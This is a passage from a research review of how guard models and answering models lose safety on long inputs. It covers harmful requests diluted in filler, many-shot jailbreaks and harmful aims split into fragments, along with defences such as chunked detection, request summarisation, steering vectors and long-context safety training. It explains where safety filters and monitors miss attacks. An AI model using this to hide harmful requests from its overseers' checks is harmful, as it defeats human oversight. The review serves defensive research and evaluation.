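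| Input | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| The unsafe passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

Recall fell almost three times as far with filler as with repetition, so length alone can't explain most of the loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause and that the 17.9-point fall with repetition is due to effects of length, such as the limits of a guard's context window.

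The comparison supports their conclusion, but it doesn't measure the two effects exactly. Repeating a passage also increases the amount of harmful text. A guard that misses one copy can still detect hundreds of others, which could hide some of the effect of length. The true drop caused by length may therefore be more than 17.9 points. However, guards probably weren't trained on inputs that repeat a page of text a hundred times, and this could exaggerate the drop. A better control might fill the input with different harmful passages, or keep the harmful share at 10% while increasing the length.

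The team also grouped the filler inputs by the share of the text that was harmful. For prompts, recall was 73.7% when the harmful passage made up at least half of the input and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For answers, it fell from 83.5% to 33.6%. Because the passages were short, a tiny share almost always meant a very long input, so the effect of share largely can't be separated from the effect of length. Comparing a 30-word passage in 3,000 words with a 300-word passage in 30,000 would hold the share at 1% while changing the length.

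Chen and colleagues looked inside six of the guards for signs of dilution. A language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much the token contributes to the next step. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the attention on the harmful passage at the point of the verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The guards' internal preference for "unsafe" over "safe" also fell, as did their recall. The three measures still moved together after the team adjusted for length, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83. The researchers acknowledge that this analysis does not establish strict causality. They measured all three as the input changed and did not set any of them independently, so something else about the longer inputs could have driven them all. In a separate test, the team artificially increased attention to the harmful passage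 in selected parts of the guards, and recall rose by up to 6.4 points. Attention therefore seems to play some part, but that gain is small compared with a 50-point loss.

### Position and subject

The guards found harmful passages more often at either end of the input than in the middle. For prompts, average recall at the two ends was 6.7 points higher than at the three middle positions in 256-word inputs, and 30.9 points higher in 16,384-word inputs. For answers, the gap grew from almost nothing to 17.9 points. Recall in answers was highest at the beginning at every length, but as answers got longer, recall at the end became no better than in the middle.

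At the greatest length, the advantage of the end position shrank for prompts too. Recall for a harmful prompt placed last dropped from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768. Unreadable outputs may have contributed, so Chen and colleagues compared individual guards at 8,192 and 16,384 words. Three guards had gaps of 38 to 44 points between the ends and the middle. WildGuard and ShieldGemma failed at almost every position, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard did fairly well at all of them.

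This pattern only partly matches that of answering models, which were usually least safe when the request came first. A guard could therefore help most with early requests, where the answering model is weak and the guard is relatively strong. Chen and colleagues tested the guards alone, so we don't know whether the combination works that well.

Filler on the same subject as the harmful passage slightly improved the guards' detection, although related text usually made answering models less safe. Average unsafe recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related Wikipedia text than with random text, depending on the length, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only clear exception. The team suggests that related text keeps the risky subject active in the guard's processing. If so, when the harmful passage is about explosives, even carefully filtered filler on that subject would make a guard more likely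 to flag the input than filler about gardening would.

She and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested five guards, two of which were general GPT-oss models instructed to act as guards, on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed the verdict for 10.9% of the questions on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Related passages tended to cause more changes than random ones, but not in every guard.

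The two results can be reconciled because the change rate includes corrections as well as new errors. Related text could change more verdicts than random text and still leave recall higher if enough of the changes were corrections. Among guards that read prompts, random passages changed fewer verdicts than related ones in Llama Guard 3 but more in Llama Guard 4. The differences in Chen and colleagues' experiment were also small, so the subject of the filler affects guards much less than the amount.

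The same study also tested filters that read answers. Each guard judged the same answer twice, first with only the question and then with the question and the retrieved passages. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. People checked 150 of these changes and found that 64% made the verdict worse.

A single passage was enough to cause many of the verdict changes, and increasing the number to ten caused few more in most guards. She et al. infer that length is probably not the main cause. Dilution could still play a part, because even one passage can greatly reduce a short question's share of the input. Adding a 180-word passage to a 20-word question cuts the question's share from 100% to 10%. But nine more passages of the same length would cut it to about 1%, so if share were all that mattered, the verdicts should have kept changing. The format may have protected some of the guards, since a standard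 retrieval prompt marks out the question, whereas Chen et al. put the harmful passage directly into running text.

She and her colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless questions that look dangerous. Adding passages changed the guards' verdicts on about 14% of these, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. Harmless passages seem to push guards towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also makes them miss some real harm. Most of the guards in the longer tests shifted the same way, and safe recall rose as unsafe recall fell in 11 of the 15 configurations.

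### General models asked to find the harm

A guard gives one verdict on the whole input, so when it misses a harmful passage, we can't tell whether it overlooked the passage or read it and judged it harmless. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three general models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked them to list the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and the harmful sentences were hate speech, offensive language or toxic comments.

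When harmless sentences were added to a fixed number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. A smaller share of the sentences they picked were harmful, but that would happen even at constant accuracy, because each added harmless sentence is another chance for a false alarm. The fall in recall is therefore better evidence of dilution. At a fixed list length, recall rose as the share of harmful sentences increased from 5% to 50%.

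When given lists, the models flagged about the right number of sentences but often chose the wrong ones. They behaved quite differently when given one sentence at a time. Llama-3-8B then caught 89% of the hate speech, but it flagged 71% of all sentences when only 38% were hateful. Its lower recall on lists may therefore come partly from flagging fewer sentences overall. This resembles the guards' drift towards "safe", and here it brought the number of flags closer to the actual number of hateful sentences.

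The position of the harmful sentences mattered even in lists of 1,500 tokens. The models generally did best when these sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last, whereas guards did better when they were at either end. The task may explain some of this difference, because a model that stops writing its list of numbers too soon will mostly miss late sentences, while a guard outputs only one word. Openly abusive sentences were also easier to find than those that only implied abuse.

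Ghorbanpour and Fraser repeated part of the experiment with Qwen and Mistral at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens and found similar patterns. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and the inputs were shuffled lists of comments, with no argument or story to follow. The results show that dilution isn't limited to guard models, but they are weak evidence of how well a current large model would search a real document.

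### Naturally long prompts and Google's own filters

Chen and colleagues' inputs were synthetic too. When they replaced the encyclopedia text with real conversations, computer code or Chinese text, the average recall of six guards still fell by 33 to 41 points, so the decline doesn't depend on English Wikipedia. But in each case the researchers inserted a short harmful text into unrelated material, and people who write long harmful prompts may spread the harm throughout.

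Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a filter on prompts that were long to begin with. One part of the filter compares a language model's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples. This part's score is the chance that it rates a random unsafe prompt as riskier than a random safe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average score was 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for those above 1,000.

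At least for this filter, the main problem was that it compared long prompts only with short examples, and long prompts produce different internal activity. When Ronchetti used long examples for long prompts, the score rose to 0.722, almost as high as for short prompts. Dilution is a weaker explanation because the harm was not confined to one small passage. A simpler method of comparing texts could recognise it about equally well from the first, middle or last 256 tokens of the long prompts.

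The guards that Chen and colleagues tested were all models that anyone can download, so companies' own filters may do better or worse. Kramár and colleagues provide some evidence on this from Google. They put requests for help with cyberattacks at the beginning, at the end or near the end of very large collections of code. Their comparable set of harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The filters included Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt, and probes, which are small classifiers that need little compute and use the answering model's internal activity as input.

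| Filter | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe that Google's team selected | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The averaging probe shows dilution in its simplest form. It scores every token and takes the mean. If harmful tokens score a on average and the others score b, then

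score of the whole input = s × a + (1 − s) × b

where s is now the share of tokens that are harmful. Suppose that a is 4, b is −1 and the filter flags anything above zero (invented figures). An input that is half harmful scores 1.5, and the filter flags it. At a share of 10%, the score is −0.5, and the attack gets through, although the harmful tokens score as high as before.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro missed no more attacks in very long prompts than in short ones, so a filter doesn't have to fail as its input grows. They did slightly better on the long prompts, but this means little because the short and long prompts contained different requests. The selected probe also did well, with false alarms on only 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, and Google used the team's findings when it deployed probes for Gemini. These results cover only cyberattacks and models from 2025, but they show that it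 is unsafe to generalise from one filter to another. Flash Lite's miss rate was only about 3 percentage points higher than Flash's on short attacks, but nine times as high on long ones. Developers have a strong reason to choose a smaller model like Flash Lite, since a filter has to read every prompt users send.

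## Finding the request before judging it

If filler weakens a guard mainly by reducing the harmful passage's share of the input, removing the filler should restore much of the guard's lost ability to detect harm. Chen and colleagues tested this on six guards, using unsafe inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words. They gave each guard the whole input, the harmful passage alone, or an equal amount of random filler. The guards flagged 47.8% of the whole inputs, 70.2% of the harmful passages, and 24.0% of the filler samples, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful passage is kept.

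The 24.0% is closer to a false-alarm rate than to recall in the usual sense, because the text the guards could see contained nothing harmful. That rate is high for encyclopedia text that other guards had already checked. The team masked the rest of each input inside the guard instead of deleting it, and this unusual setup may have caused some of the alarms.

The researchers also knew where the harmful passage was, but a deployed filter isn't given its location. It can check every part of the input separately, or try to identify the user's request and judge only that.

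### Checking every segment

Chen and colleagues call the first approach chunked detection. It has three steps:

1. Split the input into consecutive segments of W words.
2. Give each segment to the guard separately.
3. Flag the whole input if the guard flags any segment.

A 50-word passage makes up about 20% of a 256-word segment, however long the input is. The method works without retraining the guard, even when a developer can reach the guard only through another company's service.

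The team's main measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average F1 of the six guards fell from 82.7% to 40.2% when the inputs were undivided, but only from 81.7% to 78.1% when they were split into 256-word segments.

F1 overstates this recovery because more than half of the benchmark's inputs are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would still get an F1 of 73.3%. The next table adds the false-alarm rate and the sum of unsafe and safe recall, where 100% is no better than chance. All figures are for 32,768-word inputs. The recall figures for divided inputs are estimates calculated here from the published F1 scores and false-alarm rates.

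| Segment size | Segments | F1 | False alarms | Unsafe recall | Sum of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1 | 40.2% | 16% | 29% | 113% |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5% | 35% | about 79% | about 144% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1% | 45% | about 85% | about 140% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.4% | 58% | about 90% | about 132% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1% | 75% | about 95% | about 120% |
| Flag everything | – | 73.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

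Segments of 64 and 512 words have almost the same F1, but the 64-word segments cause more than twice as many false alarms. The largest segments had the highest sum of recalls, and every segment size had a higher sum than leaving the input whole. None came close to the 164% that the same guards reached on undivided 256-word inputs.

Using a better guard may help as much as dividing the input into segments. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which wasn't among the six guards, scored 149% on the longest inputs, undivided. It missed more harmful passages than the six did with segments but raised far fewer false alarms.

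### Where segments help and what they cost

The best segment size varies with the guard and the length of the input, so Chen and colleagues added a routing step. The guard first reads the whole input. If the guard doesn't flag it, a lookup table either keeps that verdict or chooses a segment size, based on the input's length and whether it is a prompt or an answer. On the part of the main benchmark not used to build the table, F1 rose from 64.9% to 82.0%, averaged over all lengths, while false alarms rose from 16.9% to 29.4%.

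Most of the gain came from dividing the inputs into segments. Across five test sets, the average score was 61.8% for undivided inputs, 82.2% with one fixed segment size and 83.6% with routing.

Two of those sets contained only attacks. The guards' recall rose from 73.6% to 100% on many-shot jailbreaks and from 65.0% to 81.3% on inputs built with the related-text method of Shah and colleagues. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the example dialogues in a many-shot jailbreak are harmful too, so nearly every segment contains something for the guard to flag. The set also has no safe inputs, so flagging too much doesn't lower a guard's score.

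Splitting inputs into segments improved two guards from the Nemotron family by about 40 points each over the five sets, Qwen3Guard by less than 2, and PolyGuard not at all. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard already did fairly well on most of these sets, so they had less room to improve. On 256-word inputs, leaving the input whole scored slightly higher than splitting it into segments of any size.

With routing, the guards processed 1.44 times as many tokens as in a single reading for 256-word inputs, and 2.94 times as many for 32,768-word inputs. Reading an input twice, once whole and once in segments, accounts for a factor of two. The rest probably comes from repeating the guard's instructions with every segment.

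Chen and colleagues also tried changing the guard itself. A language model computes attention in many small components called heads, and in these guards a small share of the heads focused on the harmful passage much more than the others did. The team made those heads focus even more on the text they already attended to most. This method used at most 1.76 times the tokens and raised false alarms only to 21.9%. However, its average F1 on the main benchmark was 76.4%, compared with 82.0% for segments, and at 32,768 words the best setting scored only 56.2%. The method also requires access to the guard's internals, so it only works on models that a developer can download and modify.

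### How false alarms add up

A guard that reads 128 segments has 128 chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability f, and that its errors on different segments are independent. It gets through all N segments without an error with probability (1 − f)^N, so

false-alarm rate for the whole input = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The table compares this formula's predictions with the rates that Chen and colleagues measured for 256-word segments. The third set of predictions uses the guards' actual false-alarm rate on a single segment, 14.2%.

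| Segments | Predicted, f = 0.1% | Predicted, f = 1% | Predicted, f = 14.2% | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 14.9% | 91.4% | 27.8% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 47.4% | over 99.9% | 39.1% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 72.4% | over 99.9% | 45.4% |

A 1% error rate would be excellent for a single prompt, but over 128 segments it causes false alarms on 72% of harmless inputs. Even a 0.1% rate causes them on 12%.

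The measured rate is much lower than expected from the guards' single-segment rate, mainly because the segments differ. Each safe input contains one short text from a safety benchmark, and some of those benchmarks deliberately include harmless requests that look dangerous. The 14.2% applies to segments that contain a benchmark text, while the other segments contain only pre-filtered Wikipedia text.

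If the benchmark text causes a false alarm 14.2% of the time, a false-alarm rate of about 0.36% for each of the other 127 segments would produce the measured overall rate of 45.4%. By this estimate, filtered encyclopedia text alone would cause a false alarm in about 36% of inputs of this length, and the rate could be higher for unfiltered documents.

This version still doesn't fit the whole column, because the measured rate rises quickly from one segment to four and then more slowly than it would if errors were independent. The errors probably cluster, with several in some documents and none in others. Averaging over six guards would have a similar effect, because an oversensitive guard soon flags nearly everything, and its rate can then barely rise.

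Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 long inputs are harmful. With 512-word segments and the rates measured at 32,768 words, the filter would catch about 8 of them and also flag about 3,500 harmless inputs. A service could not refuse that many, but it could send the flagged segments to a larger model for a second opinion, which would take much less computation than having that model read every document in full. The larger model might also need some of the surrounding text, because a paragraph on how a fraud works can look harmful without the heading that identifies it as part of a police report.

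A stricter threshold can also reduce false alarms if the guard gives a score instead of just a label. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studied a prompt injection detector that scores many short windows of a document and uses the highest score. At a fixed threshold, its false alarms rose with document length. A 2,000-word document produced 402 windows, enough for a 1% error rate per window to cause false alarms on 98% of such documents. The threshold was the problem, because the detector remained very good at scoring documents with an injection above those without one, with barely any decline as length grew.

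The threshold must become much stricter as documents grow. If a guard's errors were independent, it could wrongly flag only about one segment in 12,700 to keep false alarms to at most 1% of harmless 128-segment inputs. A guard that confuses harmful and harmless text as often as the six tested here could reach that rate only by missing most of the harmful text.

Splitting text into segments involves the same trade-off in other tasks. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) divided computer code into blocks and asked models to find security flaws in them. Recall improved by more than 37% on average, but precision fell because more of the blocks contained no flaw. The best block size varied considerably with the kind of flaw.

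### Requests that cross a boundary

Cutting an input at fixed points can split a harmful request between two segments. If segments are W words long and a request of m words, no longer than a segment, falls at a random place in the input, a boundary splits it with probability (m − 1)/W. For a 50-word request, that is about 10% with 512-word segments, 19% with 256-word segments and 77% with 64-word segments. A guard may still recognise one of the parts, but the method is supposed to show it the whole request.

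Overlapping segments solve most of this problem. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes windows of 512 tokens, each starting 256 tokens after the previous one. Any passage of up to 257 tokens, or roughly 190 words, then appears whole in at least one window. In general, the limit is the window's length minus the step between windows, plus one. This overlap roughly doubles the text that the guard reads. It also adds opportunities for false alarms, though probably fewer than twice as many, since neighbouring windows share half their text.

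Overlapping segments can't help when no single passage contains the request, as with the scattered fragments that Fu and colleagues tested. Two fragments placed at random in a 64,000-token input would land in the same 512-token segment less than 1% of the time. A guard could judge every segment correctly and still let the input through, because the fragments are harmful only in combination.

Checking segments separately might catch some of these inputs, since more than half of the sets contained at least one piece that hinted at harm. But a guard strict enough to flag a hint would also flag many ordinary documents about crime or computer security. Larger segments would keep more of the pieces together, but they would also bring back the dilution that segments are meant to prevent. A filter therefore has to combine information from different segments before judging it.

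### Working out what the user wants

The request is easiest to isolate when a service already keeps it separate from the document, as many do when a user attaches a file and types a question. The service can then show the model only the question and stop if the model refuses. This might have recovered much of the safety that Llama-3.1-8B lost when Lu and colleagues added documents to their requests. It would not have recovered all of it, because some of the model's safe responses to bare requests were presumably not refusals. The check also wouldn't help when the question is innocent and the harm is in the file.

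When the request and the other text arrive together, a model can try to extract the request. *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the LongGuard team) tested a method of this kind. Before answering a prompt, the model writes a short summary of what the user wants, or one summary per segment if the prompt is longer than 500 tokens. It then receives each summary as a new request, preceded by a short phrase chosen in advance because it made the model more likely to refuse harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones. If the model refuses any of the summaries, the system rejects the original prompt. Otherwise, the model answers the prompt as usual.

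The team tried six jailbreak methods on four open models from 2023. A judge rated the answers from 1 (safe or a refusal) to 5 (highly harmful). A second judge rated the quality of answers to ordinary questions, also out of 5.

| Model | Harm score, no defence | Harm score, with SAID | Answer quality, no defence | Answer quality, with SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.76 |
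| Vicuna-13B | 3.05 | 1.03 | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.55 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 4.00 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.39 |

The summaries helped these models recognise requests disguised by the jailbreaks. Summarising each segment separately lowered harm scores further, particularly for a jailbreak that spreads the request across a nested story. But the tests used jailbreak prompts, not requests inside long reports or books, so they provide little evidence about inputs of tens of thousands of tokens.

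Several problems would grow with input length. A 64,000-token input has 128 segments of 500 tokens, so the model would need at least 128 calls to summarise them, and another 128 to test the summaries if each segment produced one. The slowdown of 4% to 32% per generated token measured on three of the models would no longer be a useful guide. Many segments of a novel contain no request, yet the model must state what the user wants from each. A chapter about a murder could easily produce a summary that the model refuses, and the false-alarm formula applies here too because one refusal is enough to reject the whole input.

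Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that combining the summaries helps with harmful aims spread across a prompt. That can work if one summary captures enough of the aim to look harmful. But the system tests each summary separately, so, like chunked detection, it can miss a harmful aim when every piece looks harmless. Asking the model to judge all the summaries together would better suit the inputs that Fu and colleagues designed. It would also replace up to 128 verdicts with one, which should reduce false alarms.

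### Restating the request in fewer words

*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller model to pick out the request. This model keeps or discards each word, and the words it keeps form a short statement of what the user wants. The system adds this statement to the instructions before the user's prompt and leaves the prompt unchanged. The answering model then decides whether to refuse, so an error by the small model doesn't automatically block a harmless request.

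This method cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 35% to 1% across Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 refused no questions in four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its average score rose slightly. Those tests consist of ordinary science and maths questions, so they don't show whether the method makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The method added only about 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per prompt. Those tokens were about 11% of the original prompt's length, so the average test prompt was only about 290 tokens long. The small model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Li and colleagues split longer training examples into pieces. If it kept the same share of a 64,000-token input, its statement of the user's request would run to about 7,000 tokens, too long to be a useful summary. It would have to learn to discard nearly everything in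 a long document, which its training didn't require.

Both studies compared their methods with Intention Analysis, an earlier defence in which the model first states the purpose of a prompt and then answers it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, attacks against Intention Analysis still succeeded 10% of the time on average, and GPT-4's scores on ordinary questions didn't fall. In the SAID tests, Intention Analysis reduced Llama-2-7B's harm score to the minimum of 1.00, but it also reduced the model's answer quality from 4.06 to 2.41. GPT-4, the stronger model, may have been better at stating a purpose without treating it as suspicious, although the two teams also measured quality differently.

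*Safety Context Injection* (2026) proposes an outside system that examines the prompt and writes a safety report. The system then either blocks the prompt or puts the report before the prompt for the answering model to read. This could in principle detect a harmful aim spread through a long text, unlike separate checks on each segment, because the report can combine findings from different places.

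SecurityLingua and this proposal both place their warning before the user's input. That may be the wrong position for a long input, because in the earlier experiments safety instructions and demonstrations protected models less when a long text separated them from the request. Placing the warning after the document would require nothing extra, and it would be easy to compare the two positions directly on long inputs.

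### Moving or repeating the request

The easiest defence is to put the user's request after the document, as Shah and colleagues recommend. A developer only has to change a template, which adds no model calls and avoids the false alarms a separate filter can raise.

Moving the request to the end of the input requires knowing which part is the request, so it works for attached files but not for a single block of pasted text. It doesn't protect against users who already put their request last, or against harmful aims spread through the document. The results of Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that it may even increase harm with an agent that rarely refuses.

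Repeating the request at the end would leave the user's text intact. In the maths tests described earlier, a second copy of the problem restored the models' accuracy, but those tests didn't measure refusal. A second copy of a harmful request might likewise restore the model's usual refusal, but it could also help a model that had lost track of the request to fulfil it. To distinguish these effects, researchers would need to record refusals and harmful answers separately, with the request only at the start, only at the end, and in both places.

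## Strengthening the answering model itself

Moving or repeating the request works only when a developer knows which part of the input it is. Otherwise, the developer can leave the input as it is and change how the model responds. The easiest way is to add a safety prompt, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests. It usually goes in the system prompt, the text that a model reads before anything from the user, so a long document can separate it from the request by tens of thousands of tokens.

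### Safety prompts and distance

Lu and colleagues tried two published prompts of this kind, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, as possible remedies on their LongSafety benchmark. The benchmark's documents are too short to show how such prompts work in much longer inputs. Lowet and Kurzeja tested longer inputs in September 2026, in the experiment that used a book about horses as filler.

Qwen3.5-4B received one of two safety prompts. The first is a short paragraph of instructions to refuse requests that could hurt people and to help fully with legitimate ones. The second is an abridged version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on the values it wants its models to have, and is about 7,700 tokens long. Without filler, both worked well. Averaged over four jailbreak methods, the attack success rate fell from 34.9% with no defence to 13.0% with the short prompt and 11.5% with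 the long one (calculated here from the published changes).

The team then put up to 65,536 tokens of the book between the prompt and the request. The prompts protected the model less as the filler grew, until the model did worse with a prompt than without one. Lowet and Kurzeja plot these results but give exact figures only for the undefended model.

Without filler, the undefended model's attack success rate is 55.2%, close to the 56.0 listed for the same jailbreak in the study's main results. The 56.0 must be an attack success rate, because one defence improves on it by 56 points, and a defence rate of 56% could rise by only 44. The 11-point mismatch between baselines described earlier came from reading the 56.0 as a defence rate. Without that mismatch, the rise to 64.1% with the most filler is better evidence that length weakened the undefended model.

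Lowet and Kurzeja think the prompts failed because the model attended less to them as they became more distant. This would explain why a prompt stops helping, but not why it does harm. Both prompts also instruct the model to be helpful, and perhaps that instruction keeps its effect longer than the rest of the prompt.

The safety prompt always came before the filler in this test, so distance and length grew together. A safety prompt placed after the filler might have kept working, as the safety demonstration did when it came at the end of a many-shot attack. That would be a much simpler fix than the one the team developed.

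### Acting on every token

For each token, a model holds a list of numbers, the activation, which every layer reads and updates. Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, v, to the activation:

new activation = old activation + α × v

To get a simple "refusal vector", researchers subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding this vector, scaled by α, pushes the model towards refusing. Because the vector is added at every token, including those of the request and the answer, filler can't separate the defence from the request.

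The team's own method, constitutional adapters, uses small add-ons that leave the model's original weights unchanged. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI behaves as the constitution recommends. The team trained the add-ons on these texts, without any jailbreaks or harmful requests. One type of add-on varies its strength from token to token:

new activation = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

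The old activation is h, and training sets w, b and v separately for each layer. The add-on has no effect on a token when w·h + b is zero or less. The other type slightly changes the weights in eight layers, which alters the activations indirectly.

Training on synthetic text also changes a model's style, which can weaken its refusals. To remove this effect, the team trained a second add-on with texts about careful workmanship that had no ethical content, and subtracted it from the first. Used alone, the second add-on raised the attack success rate on one jailbreak from 56% to about 95%. Reversing its effect also made the model less safe, so the subtraction does more than cancel a tendency to comply.

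The refusal vector and the adapters kept working at every length up to 65,536 tokens, and the adapters did best. The adapters' training texts were no longer than 8,192 tokens, so their effect carried over to inputs about eight times as long.

These results support the explanation based on distance, but the filler test used only one jailbreak method. Qwen3.5-4B is also unusual because three quarters of its layers use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed amount of memory. A prompt's influence might weaken more slowly in a model without such layers. In the study's wider tests, the adapters' effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other small models.

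### What the adapters cost

The next table compares the defences on prompts without filler. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, and a partial refusal counts as half a refusal. The figures are calculated from the published changes, and those for the adapters are averages over three training runs.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Coding tasks passed | Correct tool calls |
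|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 5.0% | 45.8% | 78.3% |
| Short safety prompt | 13.0% | 10.3% | 44.4% | 76.9% |
| Constitution prompt | 11.5% | 13.0% | 44.9% | 71.6% |
| Refusal vector | 10.9% | 15.1% | 43.9% | 77.4% |
| Adapter on activations | 11.5% | 25.8% | 38.1% | 65.2% |
| Adapter on weights | 3.9% | 24.3% | 25.0% | 64.0% |

The adapter on weights was the strongest defence, but it cut the share of coding tasks passed by almost half. Scores on general knowledge and school maths fell much less. Both adapters made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts, though the rate varied between training runs, from 12% to 40% for the adapter on weights. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the undefended model already refused 76%, and the adapters raised this to between 83% and 85% on average.

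The refusal vector also withstood long filler and hardly affected coding or tool use, so it looks like the better choice for a developer worried only about filler. The adapters had a clearer advantage against attacks that build up over a conversation. Two such attacks succeeded 99% and 95% of the time with no defence, 91% and 88% with the refusal vector, and 75% and 59% with the adapter on weights, the most effective of these defences.

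Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising α only in sessions that a monitor has flagged, which would spare most users the drawbacks of a higher α. But the monitor would then have to detect harm in long inputs, where many filters do badly unless they check the text in segments.

### Training on long examples

Developers can also train the model on long inputs. Huang and colleagues built a training set for this purpose, also called LongSafety. It contains about 17,000 examples, which average 40,900 tokens. Each example pairs a long text and a question with a safe answer. The examples cover eight tasks, although the abstract says ten. In five tasks, only the question is harmful or misleading. Two tasks use texts with some harmful passages, and one uses texts that are harmful throughout.

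The team trained six small open models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The examples were longer than that on average, so some must have been shortened or left out. Training took 1,000 steps of eight examples each, and most of the improvement came in the first 400 steps.

The table shows scores before and after training. The safe response scores come from LongSafetyBench, the short jailbreaks come from SALAD-Bench, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

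| Model | Safe response, long inputs | Score on short jailbreaks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 5.9 → 27.6 | 68.2 → 67.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 7.4 → 40.5 | 62.1 → 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 7.3 → 41.7 | 73.2 → 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 12.7 → 47.3 | 62.0 → 61.9 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 38.5 → 57.6 | 68.2 → 67.7 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 30.3 → 66.5 | 72.8 → 72.9 |

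Every model became safer on both kinds of input, with little loss of ability. MMLU scores changed by about half a point at most. Scores on one test of long-document skills rose in all six models, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.6 points on another. But Huang and colleagues list no test for needless refusals, the main drawback of several other defences.

Some of the improvement on long inputs may come from a general preference for cautious answers. Safe response rose by an average of only 1.3 points on the benchmark tasks that the training set also covered, but by 11.9 on the other tasks (both averages calculated here). The team interprets the gains on unfamiliar tasks as a sign that the training generalises. That may be right, but a model that had only learned to prefer the most cautious option would also improve, because that option often ranks first. Scoring written answers to both harmful and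 harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations.

The questions and answers alone produced a little over three fifths of the improvement in both models, and including the long texts added the rest. To measure this, the team also trained the models on a version of the data without the long texts, adding the same general long-document data to both versions. Llama-3.1-8B's safe response rate rose from 43.2% to 50.4% with the shortened examples and to 54.5% with the full ones. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 51.4% to 59.1% and 63.7%, respectively.

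Oddly, including the long texts in training mattered more for short jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.7% on these after training on the full examples but only 13.8% after training on the shortened ones, and Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap. Many jailbreaks surround a request with other text, so training a model to refuse requests inside long documents may also help it resist them.

### Beyond the training length

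Huang and colleagues also tested the six models with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, well beyond the 32,000 used in training. The average gain in safe response was 7.7 points at the training length, 7.8 at 64,000 and 7.7 at 128,000. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, as its gain shrank from 7.4 points to 3.4 and then 1.4.

Most of the gain therefore seems to carry over, but the test is weaker than it looks because these lengths are only upper limits. The team cut the middle out of any text that exceeded them and left shorter texts unchanged, so a text of 30,000 tokens was the same input in every test. A stronger test would pad each text to the full length with filler and keep the question fixed.

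The adapters provide better evidence in one respect, because the filler grew to several times the length of their training texts. Both studies suggest that safety training can work on texts longer than those it covers. However, the short safety datasets that Huang and colleagues tried for comparison improved safe response by at most about 3 points, even with general long-document data added. The content of the training examples seems to matter at least as much as their length.

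### More reasoning before the answer

Some models have a setting that lets developers make them reason for longer before answering, without retraining. Fu and colleagues tested this on harmful aims split into fragments, which models often fail to refuse. The table gives GPT-oss-120b's safety rate, averaged over the three inferred forms.

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
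| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

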